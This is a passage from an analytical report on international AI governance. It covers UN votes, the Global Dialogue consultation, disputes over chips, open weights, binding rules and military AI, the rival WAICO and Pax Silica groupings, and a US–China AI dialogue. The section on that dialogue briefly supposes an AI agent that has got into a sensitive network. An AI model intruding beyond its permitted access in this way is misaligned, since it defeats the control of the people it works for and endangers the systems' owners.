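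The 117 to 2 vote for the UN Panel's members makes the United States look more isolated than it is, because the majority supported a group of scientists with no power over anyone. If the vote had been on an international regulator, many more governments would probably have sided with the United States, including some that criticise it for refusing to cooperate.

Two moves by the United States in September 2026 looked like a change in American policy. On September 25, it announced a dialogue on AI with China, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Four days later, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditing, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal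 force.

Neither move changed the American position on international bodies. The accord has no foreign party, the dialogue has only one, and neither gives an international organisation a role. Kratsios had repeated his objection to a global regulatory scheme two days before the announcement about China. But the administration has now accepted that advanced AI needs some outside checks and that the subject is worth discussing with its main rival. This might make a narrow agreement on incidents easier to reach, most likely between the United States and China alone.

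### Safety or development first

The best evidence on priorities comes from the written consultation before the Global Dialogue. It closed on 30 April 2026 with 1,532 unique submissions, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Respondents gave their region and type of organisation. They then chose up to four of the Dialogue's seven subjects as priorities for urgent action, as the form completed by the OECD (2026) shows. CCG, an Indian research centre, and GNI, an alliance of companies and campaigners, answered the same question (CCG and GNI, 2026).

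ITU reports the order of priorities (capacity-building first for governments alone, safety first for most other groups) but not the number of votes for each subject, so the gap could be small. For example, if 90% of governments chose capacity-building and 85% chose safety, and the figures for campaigners were reversed, the two groups would have different first choices even though a large majority of each had chosen both subjects.

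The method also doesn't measure how strongly respondents felt. A respondent who cared intensely about safety and mildly about three other subjects gave all four the same weight. The top-ranked subject is the one that the most respondents included among their priorities, which may not be the one they considered most important.

Governments can have supplied only a small part of the 1,532 submissions, about an eighth if every UN member sent exactly one. Aneja and Gupta report that civil society was the largest group and that more than half of submissions came from Asia and Africa. These continents have slightly more than half of the UN's members and over three-quarters of the world's people, so the response was fairly broad.

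Neither Aneja and Gupta nor ITU gives the ranking by region. This matters because developing countries make up more than two-thirds of the UN's members, so the governments' preference for capacity-building could be one that poorer countries hold and rich ones do not. But many of the campaigners and academics who put safety first presumably also came from Asia and Africa. If so, governments in those regions may have different priorities from the organisations that work there. Only a breakdown by both region and type of respondent could settle the question.

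The speeches in Geneva fit the first explanation better. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, said that AI was "first and foremost a development issue" and asked for capacity-building to become a permanent part of international cooperation, with voluntary funding. Libya's leader said that Africa had fewer than 2% of the world's data centres. Costa Rica's minister said that Latin America and the Caribbean had attracted 1% of global investment in AI, though the region has more than 660 million people. For these governments, the most immediate danger is that they will depend on technology they can't afford, inspect or adapt.

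The European Union's representative, Roberto Viola, emphasised independent science and warned against a race to the bottom, according to Tanner and colleagues. The American speech was closer to the developing countries' view that AI should be adopted quickly. The United States and the Group of 77 want growth, but they disagree about who should pay for it and whether companies should have to share their technology.

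Developing countries also raise safety concerns. The Group of Friends asked governments to share risk-assessment tools and safety testing data, and Cambodia wanted cooperation on monitoring incidents. "Capacity-building" can also include safety work. The Group of 77 listed regulatory authorities among the institutions that need support, so a ministry that chose capacity-building may have wanted staff who could test a model before a hospital used it.

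Aneja and Gupta question the assumption that more access to AI is always good for poor countries. They argue that this assumption draws attention away from who profits when a risky technology spreads, and from whether AI works in development projects. Few governments have taken up this criticism, perhaps because doing so would mean asking for less help.

### Human rights and state sovereignty

Switzerland spoke in Geneva for the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights on the internet. It said AI governance must rest on international human rights law and involve people outside government, and warned about arbitrary surveillance. The Group of Friends told the same session that all countries had a right to choose their own path and to safeguard "technological sovereignty, national security, and development interests".

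A government can endorse both statements, since human rights law also leaves states some choice. The conflict arises when a government uses AI against its own citizens. The Freedom Online Coalition considers this open to international criticism, while China has long resisted outside judgement of its domestic policies. Developing countries with no particular wish to monitor their citizens may still support the language on sovereignty, because rich countries have attached conditions to the aid they give them.

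The Group of Friends also said that AI suppliers should obey the laws of the countries where people use their products, particularly laws on data and information security. A government that censors the press could use this principle to make a foreign chatbot refuse political questions. The European Union applies much the same principle when it requires American companies to obey the AI Act. The two sides disagree more about what national law may demand of foreign developers than about whether it should bind them.

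"Sovereignty" has become a popular word among Western governments too, though they use it for different purposes. The United States uses it to reject UN oversight. Spain's minister paired it with competitiveness, and Portugal's applied it to language, describing a new model built for Portuguese. These European governments mainly want to depend less on foreign technology, much of it American. A text that praises sovereignty could therefore attract wide support without resolving these differences.

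The United States has also moved away from its former partners on this question. In January 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered its withdrawal from both the IPCC and the Freedom Online Coalition. Less than two years earlier, the United States had sponsored the UN's strongest resolution on AI and human rights.

Campaigners have asked governments to name the practices they would prohibit. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five coalitions proposed a list that included biometric mass surveillance, harmful social scoring and systems that help people make weapons of mass destruction. They wanted the Dialogue's co-chairs to include such examples in their summary. None of these practices is among the co-chairs' four areas of convergence. Aneja and Gupta also found that domestic surveillance was largely missing from the Dialogue. Governments seem to find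 it easier to agree that AI must respect human rights than to name the systems that violate them.

### Access to chips, models and open weights

The United States wants friendly countries to buy American AI and wants to keep the most powerful technology from its rivals. It has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Trump said in December 2025 that he would let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful but not leading chip, to approved Chinese customers. In June 2026 his government tightened its policy with the controls on Anthropic's models, which shut out allies too.

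Friendly governments can join Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. Ten partners joined at its June 2026 summit, bringing the total to 24, according to Tanner and colleagues. The new partners included the European Union and Germany, but also Argentina, El Salvador, Kazakhstan and Panama. The summit took place less than two weeks after the restrictions on Anthropic's models, so governments evidently still wanted American technology.

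China presents itself as the more generous supplier. Its minister in Geneva described open-source AI as "a shared asset for all humanity" and said Chinese models such as DeepSeek had made AI much cheaper to adopt. Several Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers learned in training, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the models. This approach also has a practical advantage for China, because its companies have trouble getting enough advanced chips and foreign users who download a model supply the computing power themselves.

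The Group of Friends urged states not to adopt "unilateral economic measures" that violate international law and the UN Charter. China's 2024 General Assembly resolution had avoided such direct language and won American support. The Group, which China helps to lead, did not need that support for its statement, so it could be blunter. China itself tightened export licensing in 2025 for its rare earths, some of which chipmakers depend on.

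Most other governments complain about concentration, whichever country benefits. Saudi Arabia's minister said that two countries held 90% of computing power, which matches the UN Panel's figures for the United States and China combined. Kenya asked for affordable computing power and safe, accessible models. Lesotho argued that open models could reduce dependence and costs, and France's minister supported them as a way to widen access.

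Chatham House describes the choice facing these countries as one between proprietary American systems and open-weight Chinese models. That is broadly true of the most capable systems, but American companies also release open models, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged them to do so. The disagreement over openness therefore divides the United States from China less neatly than the disagreement over chips does.

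Openness also conflicts with some of the safety measures that governments say they want. A developer can't withdraw a model that thousands of people have downloaded, or stop them from removing its safeguards. A government without its own developers may reasonably accept this risk, since access to a closed foreign model can end suddenly, as it did for Anthropic's customers. The risk is harder to accept for models that could help someone attack a power grid or make a biological weapon, because the victims may live in a country that had no say in the release.

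### Binding rules or voluntary commitments

Some of the clearest requests for binding rules in Geneva came from small states. Eswatini's prime minister said that voluntary principles "are not enough". He wanted rules auditors could check, remedies people could use, and enforcement at the national level and above. Luxembourg's prime minister said governments must be ready to make binding international rules wherever voluntary principles fell short. Algeria hoped for a "just, responsible global agreement".

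None of these countries is home to a leading developer of advanced AI, so binding rules would put little burden on their own companies. These countries would also gain more from the rules than a large country would. The United States or the European Union can put pressure on a big company through its own law, but if Eswatini tried to do the same, the company might withdraw its product from the country.

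Other developing countries want a lighter approach. Cambodia's minister said that governance should enable AI's potential, "not constrain it", and called for technology companies to join governments as partners. In its guidelines of November 2025, India saw no immediate need for a separate AI law and included "innovation over restraint" among the principles. India has more reason than Eswatini to be cautious about regulation, because it has a large software industry and hopes to build more of its own models.

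Governments can support binding law at home and still oppose it internationally. China has compulsory rules for AI services, but in Geneva it asked for frameworks, standards and norms, without proposing a treaty. Costa Rica wanted national systems to work together but said this must not oblige countries to adopt the same laws. When the technology changes, a treaty is harder to amend than a domestic law because other governments must agree.

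The rich democracies also differ on whether to regulate AI through a general law. The EU has the AI Act, and South Korea's general AI law took effect in January 2026. Britain has no comparable law, and the Trump administration relies on companies to agree to rules voluntarily. The September accord may still change what the six American companies do, since it includes outside auditors. But a later president or a company under commercial pressure can abandon it, and foreign governments have no right to object.

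### Military use

Members of the General Assembly have voted several times on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, but never on a treaty for civilian AI. António Guterres told the Geneva meeting that international law must ban autonomous weapons that kill people without human control. Governments have discussed the subject for years under a treaty on conventional weapons, where they decide by consensus. Supporters of stronger rules therefore also took it to the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and can adopt resolutions by majority vote.

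In November 2023 the Committee adopted its first resolution on these weapons by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The United States voted in favour, India and Russia voted against, and China abstained. In November 2025 the Committee adopted a later resolution by 156 votes to 5, again with 8 abstentions. The United States voted against it, together with Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea.

The vote totals hardly changed, but the loss of American support matters because these resolutions mainly serve to prepare for a treaty, and a treaty without the largest military power would not cover many of the most advanced weapons. India's opposition in 2023 was partly to the choice of forum. It objected that a second process would undermine the talks on conventional weapons.

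A less demanding text on military AI in general had wider support. The Netherlands and South Korea proposed it, and the full Assembly adopted it in December 2024 by 159 votes to 2 (Russia and North Korea), with 5 abstentions. It focused on studying the subject and collecting governments' views. States apparently find it easier to discuss military AI as a whole than to restrict the weapons that most worry campaigners.

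The Netherlands and South Korea also started a series of summits on responsible military AI, where each government decides whether to sign.

| Summit | Governments that backed the text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 attending | No | No |

The non-binding text from A Coruña, in Spain, affirmed that people remain responsible for weapons that use AI and encouraged clear chains of command. Britain, France, Germany, Canada and South Korea signed it. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves while an adversary does not. His explanation fits the great powers best, but it doesn't fully explain why the number of signatories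 fell by about 25, because many of the missing states have no advanced military AI to give up.

American policy has meanwhile become more protective of the government's freedom to use AI. Tanner and colleagues report that in June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum ordering an update of the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons within 90 days and requiring agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. The administration is unlikely to accept such limits in a treaty, since it won't accept them from its suppliers.

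### Positions compared

The table dates each position because several governments have changed theirs. Britain, an OECD member, and Saudi Arabia, a non-member, represent the middle powers. The table omits votes on military AI, which are discussed above, because members of the EU and the Group of 77 cast them separately.

| Government or group | Authority of international bodies | Main priority | Access to technology | Binding rules |
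|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Led a UN resolution (March 2024); rejects centralised governance (September 2025 and 2026) | Adoption and growth (July 2026) | Exports to partners; controls that also affected allies (June 2026) | No compulsory licensing before release (June 2026) |
| China | UN as the main channel, with consensus (July 2026) | Balance of development and safety (July 2026) | Open models; opposition to unilateral measures (July 2026) | Compulsory at home; agreed norms abroad (July 2026) |
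| European Union | Supports an independent UN Panel (February 2026) | Independent science and no race to the bottom (July 2026) | Joined Pax Silica (June 2026) | AI Act in force, with some duties postponed (2026) |
| India | Wants the UN Panel to keep strictly to its mandate (June 2026) | Innovation over restraint (November 2025) | Joined Pax Silica (February 2026) | No separate AI law for now (November 2025) |
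| Group of 77 | Wants more coherent UN work on AI (July 2026) | Development "first and foremost" (July 2026) | Technology transfer and voluntary funding (July 2026) | Room for each country to set its own policy (July 2026) |
| Britain | One set of global principles and standards (September 2026) | National security (February 2025) | Member of Pax Silica (August 2026) | No general AI law (2026) |
| Saudi Arabia | Presents itself as a partner of the UN (July 2026) | Wider access to AI (July 2026) | More computing power outside the two leading countries (July 2026) | Adheres to the OECD's voluntary principles (2026) |

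The United States changed its position most, after a change of president. China's language has been steadier, although China backed the text of the first summit on military AI and neither of the later ones. India's position depends heavily on who would have to act. It supports developing countries' requests for help but resists recommendations about its own policy.

### Which disagreements follow the OECD line

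The disagreement over development comes closest to dividing OECD members from everyone else. Poorer governments want funding and technology transfer, and the OECD's mostly rich members would have to supply much of both. The division is imperfect, however, because Chile, Colombia and Costa Rica belong to both the OECD and the Group of 77. OECD members also don't all have the same priorities, since the United States talks more about growth than about safety.

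Disagreements over human rights and sovereignty only partly follow OECD membership. Most of the governments that want stronger language on rights are OECD members, but the Freedom Online Coalition also includes Kenya, Ghana and Argentina, which are not. Since its withdrawal, the United States, the OECD's most powerful member, has been less committed to this work than some developing countries. The Group of Friends directs its complaint about export controls mainly at the United States, but the controls on Anthropic's models gave other OECD members a grievance too.

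Three of the disagreements divide OECD members. The United States was the only member to vote against the UN Panel, while the EU and other members defended it. The EU and South Korea chose general AI laws that the Trump administration does not want. Most members supported a 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons, but the United States and Israel voted against it. A meeting limited to OECD countries would avoid the argument with China about human rights but not these three disputes.

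Developing countries disagree most about binding rules and about which great power to work with. Eswatini wants enforceable international law, whereas Cambodia and India want rules that still allow innovation. El Salvador, which co-chaired the Global Dialogue, spoke there about joining Pax Silica, while Kenya signed the agreement for China's new organisation. Developing countries also disagree about autonomous weapons, and many have voted for new rules that India opposed in 2023. The Group of 77 can take a common position on funding because nearly all its members would gain from it, but it is much less useful as a negotiating bloc when a rule would constrain some members and protect others.

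## How governments choose among forums and build rival ones

A government that expects to lose an argument in one body can take it to another. Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons did this when they went from consensus talks to the General Assembly's First Committee, which can decide by vote. Governments have many such opportunities on AI because many bodies deal with it and none has authority over the rest. China and the United States have gone further, each founding its own grouping.

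### Three moves open to a dissatisfied government

A government is forum shopping when it takes an issue to the body whose members and rules favour its position. This takes few resources because the body already exists. Britain's plan to pursue global AI principles through the G20 looks like an example, since Britain will chair the G20 in 2027 and can shape its agenda. But governments that lose in one forum can ignore the result or take the issue to another forum.

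Regime shifting is a more lasting change, in which governments move rule-making on a subject from one existing body to another. Laurence Helfer (2004), in *Regime Shifting*, studied the best-known case, intellectual property. In the 1980s the United States and other rich countries wanted stronger patent and copyright rules than they could get in the UN's intellectual property agency, where developing countries were in the majority. They took the subject into world trade talks, where they could offer access to their markets in exchange. The resulting 1994 agreement could be enforced through trade penalties. Developing countries later responded by raising the subject in bodies that deal with health and biodiversity.

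No government has managed anything similar with AI. Many developing countries want the UN to take over more of the work that smaller bodies do now, but they have little to offer the United States in return for moving it there.

The third move is to found a new body. *Contested Multilateralism* (Julia Morse and Robert Keohane, 2014) calls this competitive regime creation. One of its examples is the International Renewable Energy Agency, which Germany and its partners founded in 2009. The older International Energy Agency admitted only OECD members, and its critics thought it favoured fossil fuels and nuclear power. The new agency was open to any UN member. The two agencies agreed to cooperate three years later, so a new body does not have to remain a rival.

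| Move | Main cost | When it tends to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Forum shopping | Diplomats' time; a result that opponents may ignore | A friendly body exists and a single text or vote is enough |
| Regime shifting | Years of negotiation and concessions on other subjects | The second body has money, markets or legal powers that the first lacks |
| Competitive regime creation | Staff, premises and funds; the effort of recruiting members | Existing bodies resist reform and the founder can afford an alternative |

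Morse and Keohane also pointed out that dissatisfied states can combine these moves with pressure inside the old body. A government can bargain harder in one body if it has another to turn to. China could therefore benefit from founding an AI organisation even if it did very little, as long as other governments took the alternative seriously when negotiating with China at the UN.

### What governments signed in Shanghai

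Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization on 26 July 2025, at the opening of Shanghai's annual AI conference. Guey and colleagues report that he presented a 13-point action plan on AI governance at the same time. According to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026), the Chinese government described the proposal as a response to the Global South's call to bridge the digital divide.

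Support was mostly verbal for almost a year. Vladimir Putin backed the idea in talks with Xi Jinping in February 2026, according to the Russian agency Interfax. But TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), which draws on Reuters, says no country had formally announced its membership before the ceremony on 16 July. Twenty-nine governments signed that day and eight more at the end of the month, and by November China counted 38 signatories. The 38th is harder to identify. KT.kz's *Kazakhstan Becomes Founding Member of Global AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Qatar and Egypt among the original 29, but neither is on the fuller list from RIA Novosti.

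The agreement sets broad aims for the organisation, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes as promoting cooperation and global governance and steering AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a group of communications authorities in former Soviet states, lists three functions that are more concrete: harmonising technical standards, making different systems work together, and supporting open-source software. The Russian outlet Klerk.ru adds coordinating national strategies, running joint research and education projects, and helping to use AI in industry and medicine.

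Of these, standards may matter most to China. If dozens of governments adopt the same technical specifications, and Chinese engineers have written many of them, Chinese products will need little adjustment for those markets. The other members could benefit too, since common standards make it easier to switch suppliers. The outcome depends largely on who sits on the committees that write the standards.

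Kazakhstan published a draft of the agreement for public comment before signing it. Under the draft, members would cooperate on governance, standards and safe development "for civilian purposes only", Orda.kz's *Kazakhstan May Become Founding Member of New International AI Organization* reported. The UN's Global Dialogue has the same limit, so neither of the two broadest new AI forums can deal with military use, which is one of the main reasons the great powers distrust each other's AI programmes.

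The official Chinese, Russian and Kazakh accounts of the agreement do not explain how members vote, who pays, or how many ratifications it needs to enter into force. Each could change the character of the organisation. Russia or any other member could block a common standard if voting is by consensus, while the developing countries could outvote China, at least in theory, if a majority is enough. If China pays most of the costs, poorer members can take part without having to find the money, but China will have strong influence over the staff and programme.

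Guey and colleagues also scored their fifteen cases on how much formal structure each had, with one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. WAICO, China's 2023 initiative and the BRICS statement each got one point, while the EU's AI Act got all five. The signed agreement would now raise WAICO's score somewhat.

China holds the official copy of the agreement and receives the other states' notices of acceptance. China and Russia have accepted the agreement, but it is still unclear whether it is in force. On 9 November Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, said the organisation would focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South, according to the business outlet Yicai.

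### An open door or a display?

On the favourable view, WAICO gives a voice to countries that the smaller bodies left out. António Guterres attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He also said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". An Asian diplomat quoted by TNW said that China had made progress with Southeast Asian countries on AI capacity-building and "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries".

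Seven of the eleven members of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc, have signed: Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar and Vietnam. So have seven of the eleven BRICS countries, but the 37 known signatories do not include India, Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates. China has therefore not simply turned an existing bloc into a new organisation.

Participants in a July 2026 discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise were more sceptical. They called WAICO "more of an optics exercise" and complained that it had few high-level signatories, few African participants and no clear commitments.

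The point about Africa is wrong, because African countries make up 13 of the 37 known signatories, or 35%, compared with 28% of the UN's membership. Ten were among the original 29, and Togo, Sudan and Tanzania signed a week after the discussion. The point about seniority is partly right. Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan sent deputy prime ministers to the ceremony, but according to Fudan University, six of the eight later countries signed through diplomats posted in Beijing. An ambassador's signature has the same legal effect as a minister's, though it may suggest that the signing was not a political event at home.

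The criticism about commitments is the most serious. *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), by CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University, reports that Shanghai's 2026 conference did produce an offer of 5,000 specialised AI training places for developing countries. Spread evenly over the 134 countries in the developing countries' bloc at the UN, that would be about 37 places each. This could make a real difference to a small ministry, but it would not give a country its own computing power or companies.

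It is also unclear what a government gets by joining that it could not get from outside. Tanner and colleagues' participants observed that China has done more to build capacity through open-source models than through diplomatic commitments. Anyone can download those models, whether or not their government has signed an agreement in Shanghai. Membership would be worth more if it brought money, reserved computing power or a vote on standards.

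Members also want different things from the organisation. Dmitry Grigorenko, Russia's deputy prime minister, told Interfax that taking part would help promote Russian technology in foreign markets. Kazakhstan wants to learn from others and narrow its technological gap, according to the Kazakh news site Zakon.kz. These aims are compatible for now, because a country that wants to sell technology needs others that want to acquire it. They may become less compatible when members have to decide whose products the organisation recommends.

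China has described WAICO slightly differently to different audiences. 吳 (2026) reported in *中國成立世界人工智能合作組織29國參與 促進AI國際合作全球治理* that China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, told his Pakistani counterpart that China had promoted the organisation together with "like-minded countries", a phrase Western governments use for their own groupings. The phrase may only have been a courtesy to a close partner, and there is no sign that WAICO has turned an applicant away for its politics.

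Guey and colleagues considered three possible roles for WAICO: a competitor to the Western-led clubs, a complement to the UN, and a place where developing countries coordinate their positions. They thought the third fitted the evidence best, and described WAICO as "a caucus with an address". This is somewhat at odds with their earlier claim that WAICO is best understood as competitive regime creation. Morse and Keohane's definition of competitive regime creation requires the challenger's rules to conflict with the existing ones or change them significantly. WAICO has no substantive rules on AI yet, so it competes with the older bodies for members and attention, and perhaps later for influence over standards.

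### Pax Silica and the AI Opportunity Partnership

The United States launched Pax Silica, an initiative on AI supply chains, in December 2025. Members sign a non-binding declaration, and the State Department coordinates the work. Unlike WAICO, Pax Silica has no founding treaty, and American officials can change its programme without approval from foreign parliaments.

Its members contribute different parts of the supply chain. Ten partners joined at the second summit in Washington in June 2026, bringing the number of signatories to 24. They were Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, the EU, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and Panama. The Netherlands is home to ASML, which makes the machines that chipmakers need for advanced chips, and Chile and Argentina have large reserves of lithium. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, endorsed the principles through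 a separate statement, and more than 12 affiliate countries also took part in the summit.

At the same summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed the joint statement on an AI Opportunity Partnership. The statement covers regulation that favours innovation, support for entrepreneurs and startups, and research and development, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the AI Opportunity Partnership*. It is closer than Pax Silica to a rival set of principles for AI, because it sets out how governments should regulate, or at least the general approach they should take. But a government can support startups and still require safety tests, so signing the statement need not conflict with the OECD's principles or even with the EU's AI Act.

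Pax Silica has some funding. On 1 July 2026 the State Department invited applications to the Pax Fund, which uses money that Congress provided for chip security under the 2022 CHIPS Act. Tanner and colleagues report that the department expected to make three agreements of between $1 million and $50 million. If those figures apply to each agreement, it could spend at most $150 million in this round.

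The money will pay for a platform that certifies the origin of chips, AI equipment and critical minerals and speeds up their shipment. It will start with a pilot at Panama's ports and customs offices, and other members will follow if the pilot succeeds. The project is modest but specific enough that a customs official could tell within a year or two whether it worked. No published description of WAICO includes a project that outsiders could check as easily.

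Even so, several participants in the July discussion questioned what Pax Silica offers, because it has no public framework or roadmap. They also thought its funding was small for its ambitions, though more was likely to come from the CHIPS Act. After the June export controls cut off allied customers, many signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to the most capable American models, which suggests that membership had not reassured them.

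This weakens what ought to be a strong position, since the United States controls leading models and much of the chip supply. It could have offered guaranteed access in return for commitments on testing or reporting incidents. Instead, it asked governments to endorse growth and kept its freedom to cut off their access. Partners that doubt American supplies have good reason to keep a Chinese alternative open. The July participants noted that several firms were already turning to Chinese models where American ones were less accessible or affordable.

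WAICO has a treaty, but its programme is uncertain. Pax Silica has a programme without a treaty. The participants also warned that the two groupings together could encourage governments to see AI governance as a choice between two camps.

### A forum of two

The United States and China have begun to talk directly about AI, without either joining the other's organisation. TNW noted that the two were still preparing their first official AI talks under President Trump when governments signed the WAICO agreement in July. On 25 September, after Trump had met Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

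A forum of two is attractive because an agreement between these countries would cover most of the world's AI computing power and need no one else's consent. The two can also discuss subjects that neither would raise in front of 191 other governments, such as an AI agent that has got into a sensitive network.

But either government can stop the dialogue at any time, and no third government is present to suggest a compromise. A dispute unrelated to AI, such as one over tariffs or Taiwan, could end the talks. Other countries would have no right to be told of incidents that affected them. The different names may also matter, since a dialogue about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would have a narrower subject than one about AI in general.

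The two governments planned another exchange by November. It is unclear whether it took place on time or produced anything. A useful early result would be to agree on which incidents each must report, because otherwise either side could decide that an embarrassing case did not qualify.

In July, the participants whose views Tanner and colleagues summarise had suggested two narrow subjects for American and Chinese cooperation: responses to incidents involving open-weight models, and reporting on systemic risks in finance. The first fits the new channel well, because a model that a Chinese company publishes can be running on American computers within hours. The participants doubted that the UN General Assembly would achieve much of substance without such cooperation. If they were right, a private channel could help the wider forums, provided that Washington and Beijing later brought their results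 to them.

### Kazakhstan signs with both

Zhaslan Madiyev, Kazakhstan's deputy prime minister and minister for AI, signed his country's accession to Pax Silica in Washington on 25 June 2026. The Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes Kazakhstan as the first country in its region to join. Madiyev signed the AI Opportunity Partnership on the same trip. Three weeks later, he was in Shanghai to sign the WAICO agreement. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, also attended the conference and said that WAICO could become a leading international institution, Xinhua reported.

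Kazakhstan apparently also endorsed a Nordic-led call on frontier AI, though the evidence is weaker than for the other two. Tanner and colleagues list it among the countries with a head of state or government on the AI for Good Global Commission, which the UN's telecommunications agency helped to launch in July.

The Kazakh government presented Pax Silica as a way to develop AI infrastructure and high-tech manufacturing, for which it would need foreign chips and investment. It wanted WAICO membership to exchange good practice and get help building its own abilities. Kazakhstan has long borders with China and Russia, and since independence it has tried to stay on good terms with both while attracting Western investors. Joining only one of the groupings would have been a much stronger political statement than joining both.

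Kazakhstan also gains some bargaining power. American officials who want its minerals have to consider that Chinese companies may make a better offer, and Chinese officials have to consider the same about American companies. A founding member can also influence WAICO's standards and procedures while they are still unsettled. Kazakhstan gives up little for these benefits as long as neither grouping asks for anything that the other forbids.

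That could change. Pax Silica's new platform is supposed to establish where chips and equipment come from, and Washington might well want to know where they end up. If Washington asked Kazakhstan to keep American chips away from Chinese partners, while a WAICO project required Kazakhstan and China to share computing facilities, Kazakhstan could not meet both demands. Neither demand is on record so far.

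Few states appear to have both joined Pax Silica and signed on to WAICO, as Kazakhstan did. Of the ten partners that joined Pax Silica in June, only Kazakhstan is among WAICO's 37 known signatories. The United States, Britain and India, which were already in Pax Silica, are not among them.

Most of this gap comes from OECD members, none of which is known to have signed the WAICO agreement, so the gap does not show that the world has split into two camps. Only five of those 13 Pax Silica signatories are states outside the OECD: Argentina, El Salvador, India, Kazakhstan and Panama. One of the five has signed with WAICO. About 24% of all UN members outside the OECD have done so, which means a random group of five would contain 1.2 signatories on average. The sample is tiny and leaves out 11 other Pax Silica signatories, but it gives no sign that joining the American grouping has kept developing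 countries out of the Chinese one.

Counting signatures also overstates membership. Georgia signed both the Council of Europe's AI convention and the WAICO agreement, but the Dutch government's treaty database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, shows no Georgian ratification of the convention. A government can sign several agreements and keep its options open for years. It has to look more closely at whether they are compatible when it ratifies a treaty, pays a contribution or changes its technical standards, and most of WAICO's signatories have not yet reached that point.

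## Whether one central body would work better than many

Kazakhstan could sign with both Washington and Shanghai because no central body sets the terms of cooperation on AI. In September 2026 its president joined the leaders of 19 other states in asking UN members to explore creating an international institution for the most capable models. Researchers had debated the idea for years. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) used the history of trade, climate and arms agreements to assess the advantages and disadvantages of centralising.

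The paper defines governance as centralised when a single umbrella body has authority over an issue, and treats this as a matter of degree. Trade is highly centralised under the World Trade Organization (WTO), for example, while environmental policy is not. The paper weighs six considerations and argues that political power and efficiency favour a central body, while slowness and the trade-off between breadth and depth count against one. The other two, forum shopping and policy coordination, could go either way. The paper predates the AI summits, the safety institutes and the UN Panel, so the events of 2025 and 2026 are a useful test of its argument.

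### Power and participation

A powerful central body can influence other organisations as well as states. Negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of clashing with WTO rules. Without such an authority, agreements can work against each other. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons in place of ozone-depleting chemicals. Hydrofluorocarbons are potent greenhouse gases, and governments took almost thirty years to correct the mistake.

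No AI body has anything like the WTO's influence. When the United States cut its allies off from two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, no G7 procedure required it to consult them. But a new body would not gain authority just by being central. WTO members follow the rules partly because other members can respond to a breach with tariffs, so an AI body would also need something valuable to withhold from members that broke its rules.

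In November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron sent a video message to the Bridgetown summit, a UN meeting on AI safety in Barbados. He argued that companies or countries should have to accept the principles of a declaration he had promoted in Paris before entering markets, according to *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Governments would need laws or trade rules to enforce such a condition.

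Another argument for a central body is efficiency. States would pay for one secretariat and send diplomats to one set of meetings, which matters most to poor states. In November 2026, a small foreign ministry that wanted to follow AI discussions among leaders or ministers had to cover three meetings in two weeks: Macron's online meeting on the 9th, the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on the 19th and a meeting in Bridgetown on the 23rd.

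However, a forum can attract newcomers without any authority. António Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the UN's Global Dialogue in July had never taken part in AI governance discussions before, according to UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules*. Fewer meetings would also do little to help a country that lacks technical staff. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six, according to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

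### Time and depth

Central institutions take a long time to set up. Cihon and colleagues pointed out that 19 countries needed eight months to agree on tariff cuts in 1947, while 125 needed 91 months in the round of trade talks that began in 1986. They expected agreement on AI to be especially slow because a few states have much more at stake than the rest, and because companies know more about the technology than governments do.

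The UN's recent record mostly supports them. World leaders agreed in September 2024 to create the Global Dialogue, which first met more than 21 months later. Shortly before the Bridgetown summit, the years-long Geneva talks on autonomous weapons produced only an extension to 2028, according to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*. Macron's much smaller group produced its declaration just seven weeks after the September appeal for a new institution.

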